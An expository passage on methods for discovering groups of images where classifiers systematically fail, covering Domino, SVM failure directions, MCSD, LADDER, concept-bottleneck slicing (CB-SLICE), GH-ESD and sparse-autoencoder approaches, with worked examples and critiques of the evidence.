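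An outside embedding can also hold text, which lets a program name a failure automatically. The usual choice is CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and their captions. One network embeds images, and the other embeds sentences in the same space. Training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from other captions. A photograph of a gull on a beach therefore ends up near sentences about gulls and beaches. Once a program has found a group of failures, it can describe the group using the closest sentences.

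A drawback of using an outside embedding is that the separability argument no longer applies, because that argument concerns only the classifier's own features. An outside network may give two groups identical features even if the classifier is much more accurate on one of them. It also has no information about which images the classifier got wrong, so a method that uses it has to supply that information separately.

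### Domino: embed, slice, describe

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed, has three steps. It first passes held-out examples through a cross-modal model, which embeds text alongside another kind of input. For everyday photographs, this model is CLIP. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so the team trained substitutes on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, using 89,651 pairs in one case. They also trained a model on 6,254 recordings of brain activity and the neurologists' reports. Domino needs only the predictions of the classifier under test, so it works even on a model available only through an online service.

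The second step divides the examples into slices. Adding each example's loss to its embedding as one more coordinate and then clustering often failed, probably because the many other coordinates drowned it out. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead built a mixture model that describes the embedding, the true label and the prediction together. It chooses its parameters to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j \; s_j \; N_j(z_i) \; p_j(y_i)^{\gamma} \; \hat p_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}.$$

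For example $i$ and slice $j$, the four factors are:

- $s_j$, the slice's share of the data;
- $N_j(z_i)$, the density of the slice's Gaussian cloud at the embedding $z_i$;
- $p_j(y_i)$, the share of the slice that has the true label $y_i$;
- $\hat p_j(\hat y_i)$, the share of the slice to which the classifier gives the label $\hat y_i$.

Expectation-maximisation fits the model by alternating between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each slice and updating the slices to match. Multiplying the last three factors in the formula assumes that embedding, label and prediction are independent within a slice. A slice that mixes correctly classified waterbirds and landbirds violates this assumption because the prediction follows the label. The model fits better when the two groups are in separate slices, so fitting tends to produce slices with one kind of outcome, such as waterbirds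 mistaken for landbirds. Spotlight, an earlier method that searches for regions of high loss, can't distinguish these errors from landbirds mistaken for waterbirds because it uses only the loss.

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions affect the slices. At $\gamma=0$ the last two factors equal 1, leaving an ordinary Gaussian mixture. Its slices may be coherent, but they don't depend on the model's errors. As $\gamma$ grows very large, the embedding stops mattering and the slices approach the cells of the confusion matrix, the table that counts each combination of true and predicted class. All the waterbirds mistaken for landbirds then go into one slice, whatever they look like.

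Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma=10$. Suppose the classifier predicts "landbird" for 90% of the images in one slice and 30% in another. A "landbird" prediction then favours the first slice by a factor of 3, which the weight raises to $3^{10}$, or 59,049. The embedding can still outweigh this factor. Domino reduces long embeddings to 128 numbers, and the Gaussian density multiplies a term for each, so a 9% advantage for the other slice on every term would be enough. The right value of $\gamma$ depends on the data, and the team advises users to lower it when slices look incoherent and raise it when the model does well on them.

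Most slices in such a fit are harmless. Domino fits 25 and returns those with the largest gap between the predicted and true label shares, $\sum_c |\hat p_j(c) - p_j(c)|$, summed over the classes $c$. If 90% of a slice are waterbirds but the classifier labels only 30% as waterbirds, the gap is $0.6+0.6=1.2$. However, a slice of half waterbirds and half landbirds, all misclassified, scores zero because the errors cancel. Domino makes such slices less likely by starting each one from a single cell of the confusion matrix. When the team started from k-means clusters of the embeddings instead, the slices mixed different outcomes too much.

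The third step names each slice. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice, weighted by membership, and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then returns the phrase $t$ whose text embedding $z_t$ best matches the difference:

$$\arg\max_{t}\; z_t^{\top}\big(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\big).$$

Without the subtraction, the best match for a slice of waterbirds would probably be a phrase about waterbirds, and the user already knows the slice contains them. Domino picks its phrases from a list prepared beforehand, so it can't return a description that isn't on the list. For ImageNet, the team put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of". For faces, a language model filled in the blanks in thirty templates. The medical lists consisted of doctors' reports.

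In tests on photographs with a known weak group, Domino ranked the group's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the group was weak. The name was among the top ten phrases in 49% to 57% of cases. These are good results for a choice among thousands of phrases, but a user who reads only the first phrase will usually see a wrong or indirect name.

*Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, the Stanford AI Lab team's plain-language account of Domino, describes a test of how well a standard ImageNet classifier recognised cars. Domino returned one slice of photographs taken inside cars and another of racing cars. A sports broadcaster would care about the racing cars, while a company that builds self-driving cars might not care about the interior photographs. *HiBug2* (2025), a later method, classes Domino with the "slice-then-tag" methods, which group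 the failures first and describe them afterwards, so a good description can't repair a bad grouping.

### Failure directions

Jain and colleagues kept the outside embedding but replaced the clusters with a single straight line per class. Their method trains a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two sets of points with a flat boundary and leaves the widest possible gap on either side. The two sets are the held-out images of a class that the original model got right and those that it got wrong. If $x_i$ is the CLIP embedding of image $i$, and $c_i$ is $+1$ for a correct prediction and $-1$ for a mistake, the SVM solves

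$$\min_{w,b}\;\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\;1-c_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big).$$

The first term favours a wide gap, the second penalises points on the wrong side or inside the gap, and $C$ balances the two. The vector $w$ is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary and points from the mistakes towards the correct predictions. The line along $w$ is the failure direction. The decision value $h(x)=w^\top x+b$ scores every image, and the images that look most like the model's mistakes get the most negative scores.

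Before training, the method standardises the embeddings and scales each to length 1. It also gives the mistakes as much total weight as the correct predictions, since otherwise, when the model is accurate, the SVM could score well by classifying every prediction as correct.

An SVM will produce a direction even if the mistakes have nothing in common. The CLIP model in these experiments outputs 512 numbers, and in 512 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 513 points, however they are labelled. A perfect fit to a small validation set is therefore no evidence that the mistakes share a pattern. Jain and colleagues use cross-validation instead, training the SVM on one part of the data, testing it on the other, and then swapping the two. Their score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct predictions and the share of mistakes that the SVM classifies correctly. Guessing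 gives 50%, and a higher score means that the mistakes follow a more consistent pattern.

To check this, they trained models on face data in which age and gender were increasingly correlated, with up to eight times as many examples of the common combination as of the rare one. The cross-validation score rose as the correlation got stronger. In another test, the score rose as they removed more of one kind of image from the training set.

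To caption a direction, the method starts from a reference caption $r$ that fits the whole class, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of more specific captions. For each specific caption, with text embedding $c$, it computes

$$d_c=\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

and scores $d_c$ with the SVM. The caption with the most negative score describes the hard images, and the one with the most positive score describes the easy ones. Subtracting $r$ leaves only what the specific caption adds. It also removes an offset between pictures and sentences. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews evidence that CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy largely separate regions, so an SVM trained on images might put every sentence on the same side of its boundary.

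The direction can also guide image generation, because some diffusion models accept a CLIP embedding as input. Jain and colleagues rotate the reference caption's embedding slightly towards $-w$ for hard images or towards $w$ for easy ones, and pass the result to such a model. For cats in CIFAR-10, the hard direction produced white cats on grass. Across the ten classes, the original classifier did worst on the hard generated images and best on the easy ones. They also used selected and generated images for retraining, which is a separate matter from whether the direction is right.

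### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that the embedding has only two numbers and that the validation set contains four faces from the class "old". The model gets both men right and both women wrong:

| Image | Embedding | Prediction | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older man A | (1, 0) | Right | 2 |
| Older man B | (0.8, 0.6) | Right | 1 |
| Older woman A | (0, 1) | Wrong | −1 |
| Older woman B | (−0.6, 0.8) | Wrong | −2 |

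Man B and woman A are the closest opposing pair. The widest gap runs between them, which gives $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$. An image at $(x_1,x_2)$ has the decision value $2x_1-x_2$, and the boundary is the line where this value is zero. Woman B lies furthest on the wrong side, so she is the most typical failure.

Now suppose that the text network places three captions as follows:

| Caption | Embedding | Score as it stands | Score after subtracting the reference |
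|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a person" (reference) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | |
| "a photo of a man" | (0.96, 0.28) | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| "a photo of a woman" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | −2.12 |

Before the reference is subtracted, all three captions score above zero, which would suggest that women are easy for the model too. Subtracting the reference from the woman caption gives $(-0.2, 0.2)$. Scaled to length 1, this becomes $(-0.71, 0.71)$, which scores $2(-0.71)-0.71$, or about $-2.12$. The subtraction puts the two captions on opposite sides of the boundary, as it should.

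To generate a hard image, the method would rotate the reference embedding towards $-w$. The usual rotation, a tenth of the angle between the two, lowers the embedding's score from 1.00 to 0.58. Rotating by three tenths of the angle, the top of the range the team generally used, lowers the score to −0.33, which puts the embedding in the hard region.

### Tests on faces and on CIFAR-100

For the test on real faces, Jain and colleagues trained a model on CelebA to tell old faces from young ones. The training data had four times as many older men as older women, and four times as many young women as young men. The model learned to rely on gender. In the test set, it correctly classified about 90% of older men and 92% of young women, but only 54% of older women and 57% of young men.

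These two hard groups made up 33% of the images but 89% of those that the SVMs flagged as likely mistakes. The SVMs picked out the rarer gender more consistently than either the model's own confidence or Domino did. The captions also pointed to gender. For the class "young", the hardest captions described men, such as a man with no beard. For "old", they described young women, which gets the gender right but the age wrong. The candidate list already contained "man", "woman" and the facial attributes that CelebA records, so the method only had to select the right description, not generate it.

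The validation set in this test was balanced, with 1,795 faces from each of the four combinations of age and gender. This makes the result better than a user should expect. Building a balanced set requires gender labels, which nobody has when the group is hidden. Balance also makes the pattern easier to learn. If the model does as well on the validation images as on the test images, women account for about 83% of its mistakes on older faces in the balanced set, but only about 54% in a set with the training proportions (810 older women and 3,240 older men).

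Jain and colleagues also ran that unbalanced version. The SVMs had fewer examples of the hard groups to learn from, but they still captured gender and isolated the hard groups better than confidence did. The same was true when the team trained a model on the unaltered CelebA data and used its standard validation set. There, women made up 39.5% of the older faces and 55% of the model's mistakes on them, a much weaker pattern than in the planted case. So the method doesn't need a balanced validation set, although the 89% figure comes from one.

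The CIFAR-100 test concerned rarity rather than a spurious cue. In each of the 20 broad classes, the team removed three quarters of one subclass from the training data, such as the beavers among the aquatic mammals. The caption for that subclass ranked first in 80% of the broad classes and in the top two in 95%. Each class had only five candidate captions, so random guessing would have scored 20% and 40%. These results can't be compared with Domino's 35% to 41%, which came from lists of thousands of phrases. The team had also chosen the subclass on which an earlier model had performed worst, so rarity was not the only reason for poor performance on these groups.

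The evidence is weaker when researchers haven't planted the groups. In ImageNet, the directions suggested that a classifier relied on coat colour to recognise red wolves and on a person holding the fish to recognise tench. To check such findings, Jain and colleagues took the test images closest to each hard caption in CLIP's embedding, and found that accuracy was lower on them than on the images closest to the easy caption. This confirms that the classifier is weak in that part of CLIP's embedding. It doesn't independently confirm that the caption describes the subgroup correctly, because they used the same embedding to choose both the caption and the images.

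Chest X-rays allowed an independent check, because the data record the patient's position. Among X-rays without fluid around the lung, 38% were taken from front to back, which doctors often do when patients are too ill to stand. These made up 55% of the model's mistakes and 60% of the images that the SVM flagged. The SVM's direction reflected a real pattern, though anyone who thought to count mistakes by position would have seen one nearly as strong.

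### CLIP, Inception and the model's own space

Jain and colleagues repeated the face test with two other embeddings. One came from Inception, an image-only classifier trained on ImageNet, and the other from the last hidden layer of the model under test. Inception did only slightly worse than CLIP. With the model's own embedding, the ranking was close to a ranking by the model's confidence, so the direction added little. Since the model fitted its training set perfectly, an SVM in that embedding also labelled every training image as correct, including those from the hard groups.

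We learn so little from a direction in the face model's own embedding because the model's last layer already draws a flat boundary there between "old" and "young". An older face is a mistake exactly when it falls on the "young" side, so the same boundary separates mistakes from correct predictions among older faces. The SVM could rediscover this boundary and get an excellent cross-validation score even if the mistakes had nothing else in common. The resulting direction is essentially the "loss component" that GEORGE used on Waterbirds and CelebA.

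This is a weakness of combining a linear method with the model's own features, and it doesn't show that those features lack information about the groups. Domino's benchmark of 1,235 classifiers with known weak groups gives a fairer comparison, because Domino's mixture model can use the whole embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured precision-at-10, the share of a slice's ten most typical members that belong to the known group. On natural images, CLIP beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the weakness came from a spurious cue, and on X-rays the classifier's own activations were competitive in such cases. An outside embedding helps most with rare subclasses, because a classifier that relies on the background has to represent it but need not represent a subclass it has never learned to recognise.

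The same comparison included BiT, another large network trained on images alone. With trained classifiers, BiT did as well as CLIP. CLIP led, by 9 points, only when the team simulated a classifier's errors instead of training one. Together with the Inception result, this suggests that most of the benefit comes from a network trained on broad outside data. Text is still necessary for the automatic descriptions, but it seems to matter less for finding the group.

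### What clusters and directions can express

A direction divides a class into a hard side and an easy side. If a model fails on cats in snow and, for unrelated reasons, on hairless cats, a single direction has to represent both failures.

An SVM can separate a model's mistakes from its correct predictions and still merge distinct groups of failures. Suppose the model is right on images at $(1,0)$ and wrong on two groups at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The SVM separates the mistakes perfectly, with $w=(2,0)$ and $b=-1$, but it gives both weak groups the same decision value, and the failure direction points towards $(-1,0)$, where there are no images. If the reference caption is at $(1,0)$, a caption at $(-1,0)$ would score as harder than a correct description of either group.

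In the second case, the model is right at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and wrong at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. No straight line classifies more than three of these four points correctly, so the direction will miss or misplace at least one group. A mixture model could fit a separate component to each of the four. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which makes this second problem less likely but doesn't prevent one direction from merging two failures.

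Jain and colleagues acknowledge that clusters have an advantage and that their own method finds only the most prominent failure in each class. But a direction is less easily skewed by a few unusual images, because it has to explain all the mistakes in a class with one simple rule, whereas a cluster can form around those few images. In their comparison of captions, for example, both methods pointed to gender, but Domino's phrases for the face data included "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of a hungry man", because Domino picks the phrases closest to the average of the slice.

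A newer method avoids committing to either shape. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each image to its ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding. Their method, MCSD, then gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, $q_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is one of $i$'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the largest share of the $n$ images that a slice may cover. The first sum rewards images with high loss and the second rewards images that are neighbours of one another. A slice can then be long, curved or irregular as long as its members are linked.

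The model's accuracy on CelebA faces with blond hair was 76.4%, and MCSD and Domino each found a slice where it was about 34%. A random sample from MCSD's slice contained only men, while one from Domino's contained mostly men. To look for a second failure, MCSD can remove the first slice and search again, and this time it found women in photographs with a vintage look. The only visible theme in Domino's second slice was that the people were women, which is true of most blond faces in CelebA.

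### What an outside embedding misses

For an obvious attribute such as gender, the choice of outside network may not matter much. Yu and colleagues tried replacing their CLIP model with either an older CLIP design or an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Accuracy on the worst slice of blond faces stayed between 29% and 34%, and the slices still looked coherent. But many networks represent the difference between men and women, so the result is weak evidence about subtler attributes.

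Training with captions changes what an embedding emphasises. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with DINO, which learns from images alone, after training both with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. They recognised ImageNet classes about equally well (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO), but CLIP was much better at telling car models apart (74.7% against 54.1%). CLIP grouped pictures by the kind of object and by any writing in them, while DINO responded more to colour and visual style. The paper did not test slice discovery, but its result suggests that a failure caused by colour or image style might stand out more clearly in an embedding trained without captions.

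What CLIP emphasises also varies with the model and the data. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) compared CLIP with a newer version of DINO on ImageNet's dog breeds and found that CLIP mostly grouped the dogs by posture, which would help someone looking for failures within a breed. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) examined 300 frames of classroom video and found that CLIP organised them by who was in the picture, including the face, lighting and background. No separable direction corresponded to how engaged the student was. If a classifier failed on bored students, clusters and directions in that embedding would probably not reveal it.

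Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a method based on Domino, but with a more recent CLIP model, first on images of dogs and then on images of military vehicles. Embeddings tend to reflect the largest object in a picture, so the method subtracts the average embedding of each class to bring out the surroundings. It then clusters what remains and asks a language model that accepts images to describe ten pictures from each cluster. The clustering doesn't use the classifier's errors, so it is similar to Domino with $\gamma=0$.

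On 887 test photographs of dogs, the method found nine sensible clusters, such as puppies and dogs on furniture, but left 53% of the images unclustered. The classifier was 71% accurate on the weakest cluster, against 90% overall. That cluster contained only 14 images, and the classifier got four wrong, too few to rule out chance. The team then damaged the photographs with artificial snow, rain, blur or black bars, which cut the classifier's accuracy to 38%. The method sorted all the damaged images into three clusters that largely followed the type of damage. The severity of the damage did not affect the clustering, which shows that the embedding picks up even slight damage. But it also means that the clusters could not separate mild damage from severe damage, which might harm the classifier far more.

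The military test was less successful. On 289 vehicle images from three videos, the clusters mostly followed the videos. One cluster, on which the classifier's accuracy was 44%, matched the video with poor picture quality almost exactly, but its description did not mention the quality. When the team combined three vehicle collections, most of the 22 clusters contained images from only one collection, which a user could have learned from the file names. Alblas and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data contain few military vehicles, and that the vehicles' monotonous surroundings prevent the subtraction from separating object and background. The classifier in the 289-image test was also the same CLIP model that supplied the embeddings, so this did not fully test an outside embedding.

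Eyuboglu and colleagues warned that embeddings trained on web data might make a method less likely to find weak groups involving under-represented people or concepts. Classifiers often fail on such groups because of the same under-representation, so the method could miss some of the failures it is meant to find.

One response is to bring the classifier's own features back in. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, argue that Domino's slices are often incoherent because it places the images directly in the image-text embedding and ignores how the classifier represents them. LADDER instead learns a map $\pi$ from the classifier's features $\Phi(x)$ into the image-text embedding. For each class, it computes the difference between the average correct and the average misclassified image,

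$$\Delta=E\big[\pi(\Phi(x))\mid\text{correct}\big]-E\big[\pi(\Phi(x))\mid\text{wrong}\big],$$

and retrieves the sentences that match it best. These describe what the easy images have and the hard ones lack. For waterbirds they mentioned the ocean, and for landbirds a bamboo forest. A language model then turns the sentences into hypotheses about the cause.

Like a failure direction, $\Delta$ is a single vector per class, but the language model can propose several explanations for it. On medical images, LADDER's precision-at-10 was 50% better than that of earlier methods, including Domino, when it used image-text models built for X-rays and mammograms instead of CLIP. LADDER still can't find everything an outside embedding could, because its map starts from the classifier's features. If the classifier doesn't represent an attribute, the map can't translate that attribute into text.

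## The case for grouping failures by named concepts

A method that finds a slice first and describes it afterwards can describe a correct slice wrongly. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CelebA, in which a model had to tell men from women and one slice contained women it had classified as men. Domino's existing captioning procedure described this slice as "man", which only restates the mistake. Another existing procedure, which picks keywords from automatic image captions, returned "native", which could send an engineer looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

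Both descriptions came from outside models that had no part in the classifier's prediction. Konforti and colleagues therefore argue for grouping failures by concepts that already have names, ideally ones the model uses to reach its answer. Each slice then has a description without a separate captioning step that could introduce errors.

### Concept bottleneck models

Most classifiers compute the label from features that have no names. A concept bottleneck model puts a layer of named concepts, such as "black bill" or "medium size", in between. A concept encoder $g$ turns the picture $x$ into a list of probabilities, one for each concept, and a label predictor $f$ computes the class from that list alone:

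$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

Training the encoder requires concept labels for the training images, which can come from people or another model. Engineers can train the encoder first and the label predictor second (sequential training), or both at once (joint training). In the CB-SLICE experiments, the label predictor $f$ is a single linear layer that receives each concept rounded to 0 or 1. Unrounded probabilities could carry extra information in their exact values, so the concepts would no longer match their names exactly.

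The bottleneck lets a user intervene on a prediction by setting one concept to 0 or 1, leaving the rest unchanged, and recomputing the label. If changing "medium size" from 1 to 0 changes the label from "waterbird" to "landbird", the prediction depended on that concept. Captions from CLIP can't be tested this way because the classifier never computes them.

### CB-SLICE step by step

CB-SLICE starts from the held-out images that the model misclassified. It first looks for the concepts that most affect the predictions on those images, using a score called the expected change in target prediction. For concept $i$ on one image, this is

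$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D\big(\hat y_{i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big) + \hat c_i\, D\big(\hat y_{i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's original distribution over the classes and $\hat y_{i=v}$ is the distribution after someone sets concept $i$ to $v$. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The method averages the score over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

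Suppose the model gives a landbird a 70% chance of being a waterbird and an 80% chance of being medium-sized. The size concept rounds to 1, so setting it to 1 changes nothing. If setting it to 0 lowers the chance of "waterbird" to 20%, the divergence is 0.53. This is multiplied by the 20% chance that the bird is not medium-sized, so the score is $0.2 \times 0.53$, or about 0.11. If the model were 99% sure that the bird was medium-sized, the same intervention would score only 0.005. The score therefore gives little weight to a concept the model is confidently wrong about, even if that concept determines the label.

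In the second step, CB-SLICE fits a Gaussian mixture to the selected concepts' logits, $h_i = \ln\big(\hat c_i/(1-\hat c_i)\big)$, which spread out probabilities close to 0 and 1. It minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{mixture}} + \lambda\big(\mathcal L_{\text{true}} + \mathcal L_{\text{predicted}}\big).$$

The first term measures how badly the mixture fits the logits. The other two use a pair of small classifiers to predict an image's true concepts and its predicted concepts from its slice membership alone. The classifiers can be accurate only if the images in a slice have the same true concepts and the same mistakes about them. Domino does something similar with class labels and predictions.

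The third step explains each slice with a second score, the expected change in slice assignment. It has the same form as the first but replaces the class distribution with $P$, the probability that the image belongs to the slice:

$$A_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D\big(P_{i=0}\,\Vert\,P\big) + \hat c_i\, D\big(P_{i=1}\,\Vert\,P\big).$$

The concepts with the highest average score over the slice's members become its keywords, each marked as present or absent. The images have true concept labels, so a user can check whether the model got each keyword right.

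The method ranks slices for human review. A slice ranks higher if its members have similar logits and the model assigns them the same wrong class, and lower if it is very small.

The keywords can separate two kinds of failure that need different repairs. Konforti and colleagues built a task in which the model adds two handwritten digits. In one slice, the concept encoder misread a 3 as a 2, so the model gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. In another, the encoder recognised both 2s, but the label predictor still gave their sum as 5. Pairs of 2s were rare in the training data, and the label predictor had not learned to add them. More varied pictures of 3s should help with the first failure, and more pairs of 2s with the second.

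### Size and background in Waterbirds

One slice in the paper contains landbirds that the model mistook for waterbirds. The slice's keywords link these errors to a wrong prediction of "medium size". About 94% of the birds with that label are waterbirds, as are nearly all medium-sized birds in front of a lake. The water in the background, which an engineer who knows the dataset would blame, can't explain the errors alone, because Konforti and colleagues report that the model classifies about 80% of landbirds on water correctly.

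The background still strongly affects the jointly trained model, which misclassified 19.4% of landbirds on water but only 0.3% of landbirds on land. The background may also explain the mistake about size. Most medium-sized birds in the training data are waterbirds, and 95% of waterbirds have water behind them, so an encoder could learn to predict "medium size" partly from the water. Because the encoder is an ordinary network with no named parts, a keyword identifies which concept went wrong but not what in the picture misled the encoder.

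A more direct test would correct the size on these images and count how many predictions became right. Neither score does this, since both weight the two possible values by the probabilities the model assigns them and don't use the true value.

The slices are also small. The accuracies and group sizes in the paper imply that the jointly trained model makes only about 95 mistakes on 3,696 validation images, and CB-SLICE divides these among ten slices. CB-SLICE clusters only mistakes, so a slice alone can't provide an error rate. To learn whether the model is weak on landbirds it predicts to be medium-sized, someone has to check all such birds, including those it classified correctly.

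### What the concept list leaves out

CB-SLICE can group failures only by concepts on its list. For Waterbirds, the team added four backgrounds to a list of 112 bird attributes: bamboo forest, forest, lake and ocean. The known weak groups are defined by background, so the list already contained the attribute the method was supposed to discover. In the digit task, the spurious cue was a red tint, and the team added "red" to the list. CB-SLICE matched the known groups better than Domino and GEORGE in nearly all of the team's comparisons, but those results depend on someone having already thought of the right attribute.

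If the concepts had not included the four backgrounds, water could still have influenced the encoder's predictions about the birds, but the keywords would have named only attributes of the birds. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs complete and faithful concept labels, and that its results may get worse when labels are noisy or missing. Another model can supply the labels, as CLIP did for the team's task with cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, but then the method again depends on an outside model.

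The bottleneck also changes the model under test. The team trained ordinary networks on the same data, and these did better on the known weak groups:

| Known weak group | Ordinary network | Bottleneck, sequential | Bottleneck, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 83.2% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

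The first, third and fourth groups have only 44 to 50 validation images each, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but all of them are in the same direction. A company that runs an ordinary network would have to train a bottleneck model to use CB-SLICE, and the slices would describe that substitute's failures. Konforti and colleagues reply that researchers often train a separate model to analyse failures, and that engineers can build a bottleneck on top of an existing network. In both cases, the explanation is faithful only to the model that contains the bottleneck.

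### Hypotheses about single objects

A fixed list of concepts is especially limiting in object detection, where a model has to find every car or bicycle in a scene. A detector may find nine cars in a street and miss the tenth because a tree hides it. Labels for the whole image can't identify which car was hidden, and the separate tags "bicycle", "person" and "hidden" don't show whether the person hides the bicycle or the bicycle hides the person.

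*GH-ESD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses whole sentences instead, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The method generates candidate sentences in two ways. In the first, a language model lists likely difficulties, such as bicycles at night, based on a short description of the task. In the second, a model that accepts images describes regions of sample pictures, and the language model turns recurring attributes into more candidates.

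GH-ESD then scores every hypothesis $h$ against every object $u$. An image-reading model looks at the marked region and answers whether the hypothesis is true of it. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers, the matching score is

$$c^{(h)}(u) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as this score rises. The method takes the objects that score above 0.5, sorts them, and fits a straight line of error against score within a window that slides along the list. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope in any window exceeds 0.2. "A dumpster that looks like a truck" passed. "Very distant cars", which most people would probably have guessed was a weakness, failed because errors did not rise consistently with the score.

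Taking the steepest of many slopes favours chance results, much as choosing the worst of fifty clusters does. Windows may contain as few as five objects. If five objects score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and the detector misses only the last, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was nearly the same (0.78 against 0.77) and changed little after correction for testing many hypotheses. Users worried about false alarms therefore have good reason to prefer the stricter test.

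To evaluate the method, the team built a benchmark from over 12,000 images. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 42 kinds of failure, half for detection and half for segmentation (outlining objects). Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these definitions. For detection, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags.

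The choice of vocabulary made a large difference. GH-ESD's 102 sentences covered 90% of the experts' slices, and 74% of the sentences were relevant to at least one slice. HiBug2 needed 3,666 tag combinations to cover 71%, and only 36% of them were relevant. The same language model wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged relevance, which may have favoured GH-ESD.

The benchmark is also easier than a real dataset. The team replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers everywhere outside the 42 defined kinds of failure, so a method could not be misled by other errors or miss unlisted weaknesses. Most of the success came from hypotheses the language model proposed in advance, which alone reached a precision-at-10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those drawn from the images. Open-ended sentences greatly extend the concept list, but it still omits failures that neither the language model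 nor the sampled images suggest, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses may be incomplete.

### Learning the concepts with a sparse autoencoder

Another way round the list is to learn the units from data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

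Each entry of $z$ measures how active one feature is, and $\sigma$ keeps the entries from going below zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while forcing most entries of $z$ to be zero, either by penalising their sum (the L1 penalty) or by keeping only the $k$ largest (TopK). Ideally, each feature then stands for one thing a person can recognise. An example can have many active features, whereas it would belong to only one cluster.

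Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used this in *BEHAVIORBOX* to find where one language model outperforms another. They took about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text. For each word, they combined 768 numbers from a separate text model, which describe the word in its context, with the probabilities that the two language models gave to that word. The 768 numbers would otherwise outweigh the two probabilities, so the team scaled up the probabilities to 70% of the input's total magnitude, a share they chose by trial. At higher shares, features tended to group words by the probability gap rather than by meaning, and at 90% three fifths of the features never became active. Domino's $\gamma$ involves the same compromise between grouping by meaning and grouping by model performance.

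The autoencoder had 3,000 features, with about 50 active per word. For each feature, Tjuatja and Neubig collected up to 50 of the words that activated it most, and kept the feature only if the probabilities the two models gave those words typically differed by a clear margin. One feature was active on "were" in phrases like "if you were", which the chat version of Llama 2 predicted better than the base version. The chat version was worse at predicting text overall, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features in that comparison.

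To test whether such differences also appear in what the models write, the team predicted which of two models would more often produce each of eight strings, such as tabs and commas. Six of the predictions held in 500 freely generated texts per model. This is better evidence than inspecting examples, because the generated texts weren't used to find the features, but the test covers only strings that are easy to count.

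BehaviorBox doesn't need a concept list, but its features have no names until a language model labels them. The authors checked the labels by hand, rewrote some and discarded features that made no sense. The method therefore avoids a fixed vocabulary but brings back the captioning step that named concepts were meant to remove. The same would apply to images, where *FailSAE* (2026), for instance, uses sparse autoencoder features to predict the failures of vision-language models.

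### Whether the features recur

If the features were the model's real units, training the autoencoder again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart in both the encoder and the decoder of the second autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on a small language model, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

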